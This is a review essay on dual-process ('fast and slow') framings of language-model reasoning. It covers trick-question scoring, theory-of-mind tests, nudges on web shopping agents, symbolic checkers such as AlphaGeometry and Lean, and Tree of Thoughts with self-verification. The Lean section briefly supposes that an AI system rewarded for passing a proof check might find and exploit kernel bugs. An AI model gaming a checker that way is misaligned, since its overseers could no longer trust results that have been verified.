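The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, differing by a word or two, and had people check them. In one pair a couch, which is too heavy to carry, becomes a lamp. They scored each model by its selectivity,

*S* = P(cautious choice | constraint present) − P(cautious choice | constraint removed)

where the cautious choice is the one that the constraint calls for, such as driving. A model that always makes it gets every question with a constraint right and still scores 1 − 1 = 0.

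| | Constraint present | Constraint removed | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models on the questions with a constraint, but fourth when the other question in each pair was also counted. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which their human raters largely agreed. Even so, the usual way of scoring trick questions overstated all ten models' performance.

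### Training a model to answer fast or slow

Trick questions are designed to make the quick answer wrong, so they cannot show where quick answers are good enough or better. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by training models towards either quick or deliberate answers. Their 2,000 questions covered ten biases and mental shortcuts from Kahneman's book, and each question had one answer they labelled System 1 and another they labelled System 2. For example, when the question is whether a fasting diet works, the System 1 answer cites celebrities who say it does, and the System 2 answer includes questions about scientific evidence and individual health.

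An expert wrote one example for each bias, GPT-4o produced the rest, and the expert reviewed and edited about a fifth of them. GPT-4o also evened out the lengths, to averages of 82 and 84 tokens, so that training would not simply reward longer answers. The researchers then trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer one answer of each pair, and tested them on ten sets of unrelated problems. These are some of the results for Llama under one of two training methods:

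| | Untrained | Trained towards "System 2" | Trained towards "System 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7% | 94.4% | 77.2% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 71.4% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |

Ziabari and colleagues conclude that slow thinking suits arithmetic and fast thinking suits common sense. The evidence for the arithmetic claim is strong, but training Llama towards fast answers improved its common-sense scores by at most 1.4 points. The gap between the fast and slow models on StrategyQA is wide mainly because slow training lowered the score. That drop was 6.7 points with one training method but 0.2 with the other.

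The training also may not have changed speed at all. Both kinds of example were paragraphs of the same length, and models trained on either kind generated text token by token. The models trained on "System 2" answers used more hedging words, such as "might" and "possibly", and assigned lower probabilities to the tokens they wrote. The labels here describe a style of arguing, confident or cautious, more than two ways of computing an answer.

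### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend "theory of mind". Their standard test is a story in which someone puts an object away and leaves, and somebody else then moves it. A child who understands that beliefs can be false will say the first person will look where they left it.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with models that answer directly on three collections of such problems. HiToM is the hardest, with chains of up to four beliefs about beliefs. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of emotions, desires and intentions.

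| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (direct) | 60.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 54.7% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (direct) | 69.4% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
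| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |

The reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMBench but worse in every comparison on ToMATO. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest. Most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were very long, most often 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged deliberation itself hurts performance on these tasks, because social problems offer few intermediate results that a model can check.

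Some of R1's failures may instead have occurred because a length limit cut off its answers before it reached a conclusion. Where the researchers could set a limit, they allowed models at most 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters of English, and R1's failures cluster around that length. The limit would also help explain why Qwen3-8B rose to 70.6% on HiToM when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. It does not easily explain the results on ToMATO, where wrong answers were less concentrated among very long responses.

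The experiment also included a small control layer, with a counter as the monitor and a cut-off as the controller. A program counted how often the model wrote "wait", a common sign that it was about to recheck its work. After a set number, the program cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. One 32-billion-parameter model improved from 57.1% to 70.1% on HiToM, but Qwen3-32B barely changed. On ToMBench, the method made little difference or made results slightly worse.

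Choosing the right mode for each question could improve accuracy further. On the 240 hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without it. Perfect selection would have given 146 correct answers, or 61%, compared with 45% for always reasoning and 40% for never reasoning. That is an upper limit, because it requires knowing in advance which mode will succeed.

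de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable view of reasoning with a much smaller test. They wrote 14 questions that alter familiar theory-of-mind stories in ways that had once confused GPT-3. Anthropic's Claude earned 10 of 14 points with reasoning switched on and 7 with it off.

Claude scored zero on the same four questions whether or not it thought for longer. In one of them, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it while he is out. The flower was in plain view, so Adu should see when he returns that it is gone. In its reasoning, Claude went through the events in order, called the story "a classic false belief task", and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. de Haan and colleagues suspect that the model needed to picture the scene. Whatever the cause, Claude mistook the question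 for a well-known puzzle and solved that puzzle instead, and thinking for longer did not prevent the mistake.

### Nudges in an online shop

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested models that take actions as well as answer questions. Their agents used a web browser to buy groceries in a simulated shop, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. For some agents, the shop preselected one product. Psychologists class such a default as a Type 1 nudge because it works without reflection. For others, the shop labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, which is a Type 2 nudge because it works only on someone who takes the information in. A third group received neither nudge.

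The researchers ran 3,600 agents on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning switched off and half with it set high. They varied which product they promoted, so that an agent would pick the promoted product half the time without a nudge.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

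On average, more reasoning made the models less likely to keep the default and slightly more likely to follow the label. This confirmed a testable prediction that Halimeh and colleagues had drawn from dual-process theory. Models differed widely, however. With reasoning on, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, down from 84%, while GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 99% of the time, up from 91%.

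The experiment tested only one nudge of each type, so the difference may hold only for defaults and customer ratings. Following the label also may not have been a mistake. An agent that knows little else about two cartons of milk has a reason to buy the one customers liked better, and more reasoning might well lead it to give the rating more weight. Still, a company can't rely on more reasoning to protect its shopping agent from manipulation, because a false label would probably work as well as a true one.

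### Similar errors, different causes

Halimeh and colleagues call the parallel with human thought "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns inputs and outputs. Even at that level, the parallel is inconsistent. In the 2024 study *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most of the wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, but in only 21.7% of cases, while Hagendorff and colleagues recorded 80% for GPT-3-davinci-003 on their own questions. The resemblance to people depends a good deal on the puzzles and the model.

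Even when language models make the same errors as people, the causes may differ. Kahneman blames the answer "10 cents" on a failure to check, but GPT-3 had no separate checking step. It had learned from text containing people's mistakes and habits of phrasing, and it could have reached the same answer by copying digits.

Psychologists support their account by changing the conditions, for instance by adding time pressure, and watching how the errors change. Li and colleagues did something comparable with the car wash. They varied the distance *d* from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated how strongly seven models leaned towards walking:

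*s*(*d*) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to walk or drive. Someone who realises that the car has to be at the car wash will say "drive" at every distance, so the curve for the car wash should be flat and below zero. In all seven models it sloped like the curve for coffee and was only lower:

*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ

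with δ between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The purpose of the trip counted as one more consideration against walking, and at short distances it was usually too weak to decide the matter. Six of the models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, said "drive" throughout, but its curve had the same slope and merely started lower, because this model had little inclination to walk even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

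A correction that only makes a model more cautious can appear to improve its reasoning. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions where a hidden constraint applied, but on the paired questions the model was no better at detecting whether there was a constraint.

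## A symbolic checker over a language model's proposals

Nye and colleagues took GPT-3's answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle as a sign that language models need a checker. In 2021 they built a symbolic one, writing most of its rules by hand. They tested it on short stories and on instructions for moving around a grid, but not on the puzzle.

### A story about an apple

The simplest stories came from bAbI, a collection of artificial texts in which people walk between rooms and carry things. GPT-3, with ten example stories in its prompt, proposes the next sentence. GPT-3 then uses a second prompt to translate the sentence into a *go*, *pickup* or *drop* command. A Python program of fewer than 200 lines, the "minimal world model", compares the command with its record of where everybody is and what they are holding. If the command fits, the program accepts the sentence and updates the record.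 If not, GPT-3 proposes another sentence. Nye and colleagues label the proposals System 1, and the translation and the world model System 2.

Suppose that Daniel went to the garden, Mary travelled to the office and Daniel grabbed the apple. The record now includes

apple.holder = Daniel

GPT-3 proposes "Mary dropped the apple there", which the second prompt turns into drop(Mary, apple). Mary can only drop what she is holding, and Daniel has the apple, so the program rejects the sentence and leaves the record unchanged. If GPT-3's next attempt is "Daniel went to the patio", the command go(Daniel, patio) breaks no rule, and the program moves both Daniel and the apple to the patio.

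Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. If GPT-3 proposes a sentence *s* with probability P(*s*), and P(*A*) is the total probability of all the sentences that would pass, then an acceptable sentence ends up in the story with probability

P(*s* | accepted) = P(*s*) / P(*A*)

The check raises the probability of every acceptable sentence by the same factor, so their relative probabilities under GPT-3 don't change. Getting an acceptable sentence takes 1/P(*A*) attempts on average, where P(*A*) is the probability that a proposal is acceptable. Over 50 stories, the world model rejected 53.1% of the proposals, so GPT-3 wrote and translated about 1/0.469, or 2.1, sentences for each one kept. Every story needed at least one replacement.

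The rules themselves take almost no computation, so the world model can afford to examine every sentence.

The same parts can answer questions about a story, such as where the apple is. On 200 test problems, GPT-3 alone got 29.0% right. Nye and colleagues also tried a neural checker, RoBERTa, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Using it to choose the best of ten GPT-3 outputs raised the score to 32.5%. The score was 100% when GPT-3 only translated the sentences and the world model looked up the answer.

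In that last arrangement the world model doesn't check anything, because GPT-3 no longer proposes an answer. GPT-3 could translate each sentence correctly, so its weakness was keeping track of the apple over a whole story, and the world model served as its working memory.

### Two checkers that reject equally often

Nye and colleagues next tried stories about families from a collection called CLUTRR. GPT-3 often produced nothing, so they instead used BART, a language model they had trained further on such stories, and kept GPT-3 only for the translating. They put the rules into Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

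In one story, Marie and her husband Robert like to go fishing, but Marie's son Allan hates it. BART continued with "Allan and his uncle Robert went to the park." The rules treat a spouse's child as one's own, and they don't allow a parent to be an uncle as well:

spouse(Robert, Marie) and child(Marie, Allan) ⇒ child(Robert, Allan)

child(Robert, Allan) ⇒ not uncle(Allan, Robert)

The replacement sentence sent Allan to Disney World with an aunt called Beverly.

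To test whether such replacements were improvements, the researchers recruited 101 people and excluded 21 for inattention or similar reasons. The other 80 saw pairs of continuations, one the checker had rejected and one it had accepted, and chose the one that made more sense. Some stories began with sentences from the collection and others with sentences the system had written.

| Checker | Opening from | Lines rejected | Judges preferring the accepted line |
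|---|---|---|---|
| World model | the collection | 17.2% | 84% |
| World model | the system | 28.1% | 79% |
| Neural network | the collection | 17.1% | 51% |
| Neural network | the system | 26.7% | 58% |

The two checkers rejected almost the same share of lines from the same generator, and both allowed up to ten attempts at each line. But the judges clearly preferred the lines the world model accepted, while they picked those the neural network accepted about as often as chance would predict. The gain therefore came from rejecting the right lines, and resampling alone did little or nothing.

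After resampling, the neural network passed 98.4% to 100% of lines, while the world model passed 96.3% to 97.1%. Anyone who judged the checkers by their own pass rates would have picked the neural network, which was the worse of the two.

The experiment is better evidence for giving a checker knowledge that the generator lacks than for choosing logic over a neural network. The world model contained rules about families written for this task, while the neural network was a general-purpose model from 2019 with no training on family relationships. Nye and colleagues suggest using the world model's outputs to train a neural checker, which might detect subtler contradictions.

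### What the rules cost

When the system had written the opening, 28.1% of BART's lines failed the check, 5.4% still failed after five attempts, and 3.7% still failed after ten. If every new attempt had failed independently at the 28.1% rate, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been 0.281¹⁰, or about three in a million, so failures must have clustered in certain stories. BART may have repeated the same mistake, or a wrong translation may have put a false fact into the record, making sensible sentences look like contradictions.

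The translation step also limits which errors the checker can catch. It recognises only a fixed list of family terms, so a sentence such as "Mark is Mary's friend" isn't recorded, and a later sentence calling them strangers could pass the check. The form of the translation matters too. GPT-3 did better when it had to write "Bob is Joe's father" rather than father(Bob, Joe).

Someone also has to write the rules correctly. Robert could be Allan's uncle if Marie had been widowed and had married her late husband's brother, but the world model would always reject that story. Nye and colleagues acknowledge that rules about cultural matters could do harm, but point out that explicit rules are at least easy to find and correct. They recommend the method where a few critical facts need to stay consistent, as in scheduling, and expect it to help less with poetry.

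The instruction-following tests show another limit. In a benchmark called gSCAN, an agent on a grid receives an instruction such as "walk to the big square" and has to produce a sequence of moves. One neural network predicts both the moves and the square where the target is. A simulator then carries out the moves, and the program accepts them only if the route passes through the predicted square, with up to 50 further attempts. The target is much easier to predict than the whole route, so when the two disagree, the route is probably wrong. These are accuracies after training on 5,000 examples:

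| Test | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Random new examples | 57.2% | 74.7% |
| Yellow squares | 68.1% | 81.3% |
| Relative sizes | 41.0% | 53.6% |
| Target in a new direction | 0.0% | 0.01% |
| Adverb with one training example | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adverb with a new verb | 20.8% | 21.8% |

If each attempt is right with probability *q*, then even a perfect checker finds a right answer within *n* attempts with probability

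1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

which is zero when *q* is zero. When the target lay in a direction missing from the training data, the network almost never proposed a correct route, and no amount of filtering could help. Adverbs such as "cautiously" raise a further problem, because they concern how the agent moves and the check covers only where it goes. The check also matters less as the network improves. With 20,000 training examples, the gain on random new examples fell from 17.5 points to 6.6.

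### A solver that runs the main loop

Nye and colleagues' checker tests only complete sentences and never reconsiders one it has accepted. *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* (Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCP, a system that gives the rules more control over the text. GenCP treats writing as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which each word is a variable with a set of possible values (its domain), and constraints limit which values can go together. A solver runs the main loop and calls a language model whenever it needs a domain for the next word. The model returns its 50 most likely tokens, and the solver deletes those that break a constraint and picks one of the rest. If none remain, the solver goes back and changes an earlier word.

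Length constraints show why this is hard for a language model alone. One task was to write a sentence of exactly 82 characters, which requires

∑ length(*X*ᵢ) = 82

over all the words *X*ᵢ (spaces and punctuation count as well). A model that writes from left to right may reach the end with two words to go and ten characters to fill, and no idea which final words would fit. The solver would have to try one pair after another. Bonlarron and colleagues therefore added BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in blanks. It lists likely final words before the solver has chosen the one before. If the likely final words have three or four letters, the solver can discard every candidate for the previous word that doesn't have seven or six. This deletion of values that cannot lead to a solution is called constraint propagation.

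On the 82-character task, the original GenCP made 444 calls to its language model, backtracked 375 times and found three solutions. The version with BERT made 359 calls to that model and 32 to BERT, backtracked 170 times and found ten solutions. On a two-sentence task with strict word and character counts, the version with BERT found two solutions, while a version without it found none. These numbers are small, and looking further ahead than the last two words worsened the results.

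All the solutions obey the constraints, but some are bad writing. One task banned the words "the", "and" and "of" from a four-sentence paragraph. The solver's example contains a long list of a character's emotions that includes "ignorance, stupidity, ignorance, stupidity, etc." Bonlarron and colleagues explain that backtracking can push the language model into unlikely text, and propose abandoning a draft when its probability falls too low.

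They label the language models System 1 and the solver System 2, and note that their System 2 holds "the primary control loop" and calls on System 1 only when needed. This is nearly the reverse of Kahneman's arrangement. The labels still distinguish a component that guesses from one that applies rules, but the solver design draws much more on constraint programming than on psychology.

### AlphaGeometry

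Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which proves theorems in plane geometry, also starts with the rules. In the company's announcement, *AlphaGeometry*, Trinh and Luong (2024) likened the system to "thinking, fast and slow", with a language model for quick ideas and a symbolic engine for deliberate reasoning.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a symbolic engine and a language model take turns. The engine starts with the facts of a problem and deduces everything it can, using geometric rules and algebra on angles, ratios and distances. If it runs out of deductions before reaching the goal, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, usually a point, and the engine resumes.

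In the simplest example, triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine can't find a proof at first. The language model then suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. Now BD = DC, AB = AC, and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so the two triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

This design avoids De Neys's switching problem because the engine either reaches the goal or runs out of deductions. A useless suggestion, such as an extra midpoint, also does much less damage than a false sentence in a story, because it wastes time but can't make the theorem false.

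Few human proofs were available in computer-readable form, so the researchers generated their own training data. They had the engine deduce facts from about a billion random diagrams and trace each fact back to the parts of the diagram it depended on. If a proof used a part that the theorem's statement did not mention, that part became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million needed such an addition. The researchers trained a small language model on all the proofs, then fine-tuned it on the 9 million.

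They tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4's suggestions | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first training stage | 21 |
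| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |

An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 problems. The engine alone solved 14. GPT-4's suggestions raised that to 15, and those of the much smaller specialised model raised it to 25. Without the first training stage, the system solved four fewer problems, although most of the proofs in that stage needed no added points. Trinh and colleagues infer that the model suggests better points when it has learned what the engine can deduce on its own.

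Later work makes the language model look less important. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the model with random additions to the diagram and solved 25 of the same 30 problems. Simple heuristics, such as preferring a point where three lines meet, brought the total to 28, still without a neural network.

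Their engine was also about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and had somewhat broader rules, so we can't tell from this comparison how well the original system would have done with random points. But the result suggests a fast checker can make up for poor proposals because it can test many more of them. Good proposals matter more as problems get harder. On a larger collection, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the engine solved 79.5% of the easiest problems with random points and 92.5% with the heuristics. On problems of medium difficulty, it solved 25.4% with random points and 50.7% with the heuristics.

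Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong. Its solution to a 2020 problem assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it. They suspect a programming mistake. Trinh and Luong had reported that a computer verified every solution, but a mistake in the verifying code could let a wrong proof pass.

Translation also remained a problem. AlphaGeometry's specialised language could express all 30 test problems, but people had translated them by hand. When Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o translate problems into their own language, fewer than 20% came out in a form that passed a numerical check. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended the original language to cover 88% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. Duan and colleagues report that this system solves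 all 30 test problems.

### Proof checkers

Most mathematics can't be expressed in a language for points and circles. For general use, AI developers have turned to proof assistants, especially Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof, which works with formal proofs of this kind, and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six IMO problems.

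Lean is a purer checker than Nye and colleagues' world model. It needs no new rules for each subject, because definitions and theorems build on the same logic, and Mathlib, a shared library, already contains much of the groundwork. Lean rejects wrong steps, so it doesn't matter how unreliable a proof's author is. By late 2026, ordinary mathematicians could check their work this way. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

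The weak point is again translation. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, and a person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless translation might read

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c*, *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

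Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean will accept it as a well-formed statement but reject any attempted proof. A mistranslation that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

Sometimes the code is about a different result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and some 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Checking a statement can also be a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional "sporadic" groups.

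The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that could have let the kernel accept a false theorem. Such bugs matter more when an AI system writes the proof, because a system rewarded for passing the check might find and exploit them.

Mathematicians had to deal with all of this in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after volunteers worked through four checks that Buzzard set out the week before.

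The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. One of them, Lean's Comparator, takes a file with the statement, a file with the proof and a list of permitted axioms, so that a proof can't assume what it is supposed to establish. Several checkers written in different programming languages also examined the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

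None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no readable paper with the code, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

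## A search program in which the model judges its own steps

A symbolic checker needs rules written in a formal language, and for most tasks nobody has written them. Researchers therefore tried having the language model check its own work. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design of this kind.

Yao and colleagues liken a model's token-by-token choices to Kahneman's System 1 and propose adding a "System 2" that keeps several alternatives open, judges how promising each one is, and looks ahead or goes back when it needs to. Kahneman's theory doesn't explain how to build such a system, so the design draws mostly on older psychology, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began developing in the 1950s. Their work treats problem solving as search through a tree. Each node is a partial solution, each branch is a step that changes it, and people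 use rules of thumb to decide which branches to follow.

### The algorithm

A "thought" in this system is one intermediate step, such as an equation or a plan for an essay. It should be small enough for the model to produce several good candidates, which usually rules out a whole book, and large enough for the model to judge, which usually rules out a single token.

A state *s* consists of the problem and the thoughts so far. The search starts from the bare problem, and in each round an outer program does three things:

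1. It prompts the model to propose next thoughts for every state it has kept, which gives a set of longer states.
2. It prompts the model to rate each of these, which gives a value *V*(*s*).
3. It keeps the *b* states with the highest values and drops the rest.

After a fixed number of rounds, the model writes its answer from the best state. This is breadth-first search. Yao and colleagues also used a depth-first version, which follows the most promising state until the model rates a state hopeless, then backtracks to the previous one. In both versions, the language model is the generator and the monitor, and the controller is a short piece of ordinary code.

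### One puzzle

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Yao and colleagues give the example 4, 9, 10, 13. Each thought is one equation, so a solution takes three rounds. Three of the possible first steps are:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes |
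| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no |

The rating prompt has the model try a few combinations and then label the remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings for each set of remaining numbers and keeps the best five sets. The numbers 10, 13 and 13 are a dead end, but they aren't obviously too large or too small, so the model could easily rate them "maybe". In that case, the program keeps them only if fewer than five other sets are rated higher.

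In the second round, the program extends 4, 4, 10. The step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which deserve a "sure". The step 4 + 4 = 8 leaves 8 and 10, which cannot make 24, and a good rating removes it. The third round gives 4 × 6 = 24, and the whole solution is

(10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24

A model writing a single chain of thought cannot drop a bad start. In about 60% of GPT-4's chains, the first equation already made the problem unsolvable.

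The tree has only 1,152 paths, the figure that *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives. There are 6 pairs of numbers to choose from at first, then 3, then 1, with four operations each time, so the total is (6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4). An ordinary program can try every path almost instantly, so solving the puzzle doesn't require a language model, but the puzzle is a useful test of how one searches.

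### Success rates and cost

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles that take people a relatively long time to solve. GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% with a chain of thought. Taking the most common answer from 100 chains solved 9.0%. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when the program kept one state per round and 74% when it kept five.

The search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, as many as some 80 single chains, so a fairer comparison gives the other methods 100 attempts as well:

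| Method | Solved | Tokens generated | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, best of 100 | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| Chains of thought, best of 100 | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt is right. This assumes a perfect checker, which for this game takes only a few lines of arithmetic. On that measure, the cost per solved puzzle is $0.39 for direct answers, $0.96 for chains and $1.00 for the tree. The tree's advantage was solving puzzles the other methods missed.

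The cost in the last row also doesn't match its token counts. At OpenAI's prices of the time (6 cents per thousand generated tokens and 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens), the token counts roughly account for the first two costs but only half of the third. Either the search cost about $0.37 per puzzle or it used more tokens than the table shows.

The search improved accuracy only slightly on problems that GPT-4 already handled well. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions.

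### How much the ratings matter

Yao and colleagues also split the two jobs between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5:

| | Ratings by GPT-4 | Ratings by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals by GPT-4 | 74% | 64% |
| Proposals by GPT-3.5 | 31% | 19% |

Using a weaker model to rate steps lowered the score by 10 to 12 points, while using a weaker model to propose them lowered it by 43 to 45. The success of this "System 2" search therefore depended mostly on good suggestions from the fast generator. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) states a similar conclusion in its subtitle, "Larger Models Excel in Generation, Not Discrimination".

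On small crosswords, gaps in the model's knowledge affected its ratings as well as its proposals. The depth-first search got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for chain-of-thought prompting, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got only 20% of the words. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct entries. It took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". When the researchers switched off this pruning, the search came across the full solution to four puzzles, three of which it had missed with pruning on. Pruning still helped overall, because without it the search submitted only one of those four solutions and its share of correct words fell to 41.5%.

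### Kambhampati's objection

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that a generator can be its own System 2. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues call language models a "giant pseudo System 1". Like Gurevich and Blass, they note that a model spends constant time on each token, and they think this rules out principled reasoning. In their view, a model retrieves an answer close to what it has seen, and that answer may be wrong.

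They see the tree in Tree of Thoughts as a way to produce varied prompts, which the researchers tailored to each problem. They say any guarantee comes from the external arithmetic check. They are right about guarantees, but the arithmetic check only scored the final answers. GPT-4's own ratings determined which states were kept, so the ratings must have been somewhat useful in this game.

Kambhampati and colleagues draw their main evidence from planning. In Blocksworld, a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks, and a plan is valid if each action is possible when it is taken and the last one reaches the goal. Across several such domains, about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid. In Blocksworld alone, it solved 210 of 600 problems without an example. In "Mystery Blocksworld", which has the same structure but misleading names for the actions, it solved 1 of 600. Names make no difference to a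 conventional planning program, so the researchers took the drop as a sign that GPT-4 was retrieving plans rather than working them out.

LLM-Modulo is a proposed system in which a language model generates a candidate plan and a bank of critics checks it. "Hard" critics test correctness, such as VAL, a program that simulates a plan and reports the first action that fails. "Soft" critics assess qualities such as style, and may be language models themselves. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out. The language model also translates plans into the formats the critics read, and helps human experts write down the rules of the domain.

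Any plan that passes is correct by the critics' rules, but the model may never guess one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a delivery domain called Logistics, but reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model's guesses were poor.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested how much soundness matters by running the same loop twice, once with GPT-4 criticising its own answers and once with a sound external program criticising them. They used 100 problems of each kind, including the Game of 24 puzzles used by Yao and colleagues and graph colouring problems, in which the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.

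| | First answer | GPT-4 as critic | Sound critic | 25 fresh attempts, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-criticism made three of the four results worse. For the last column, the researchers gave GPT-4 no criticism and repeated the original prompt until the verifier accepted an answer. In three domains, this worked better than detailed feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism hardly matters, but they discuss an exception, Blocksworld, only briefly. In that domain, success reached 60% when the sound critic reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it identified the first error.

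They also tested GPT-4 purely as a judge of proposed solutions:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% |
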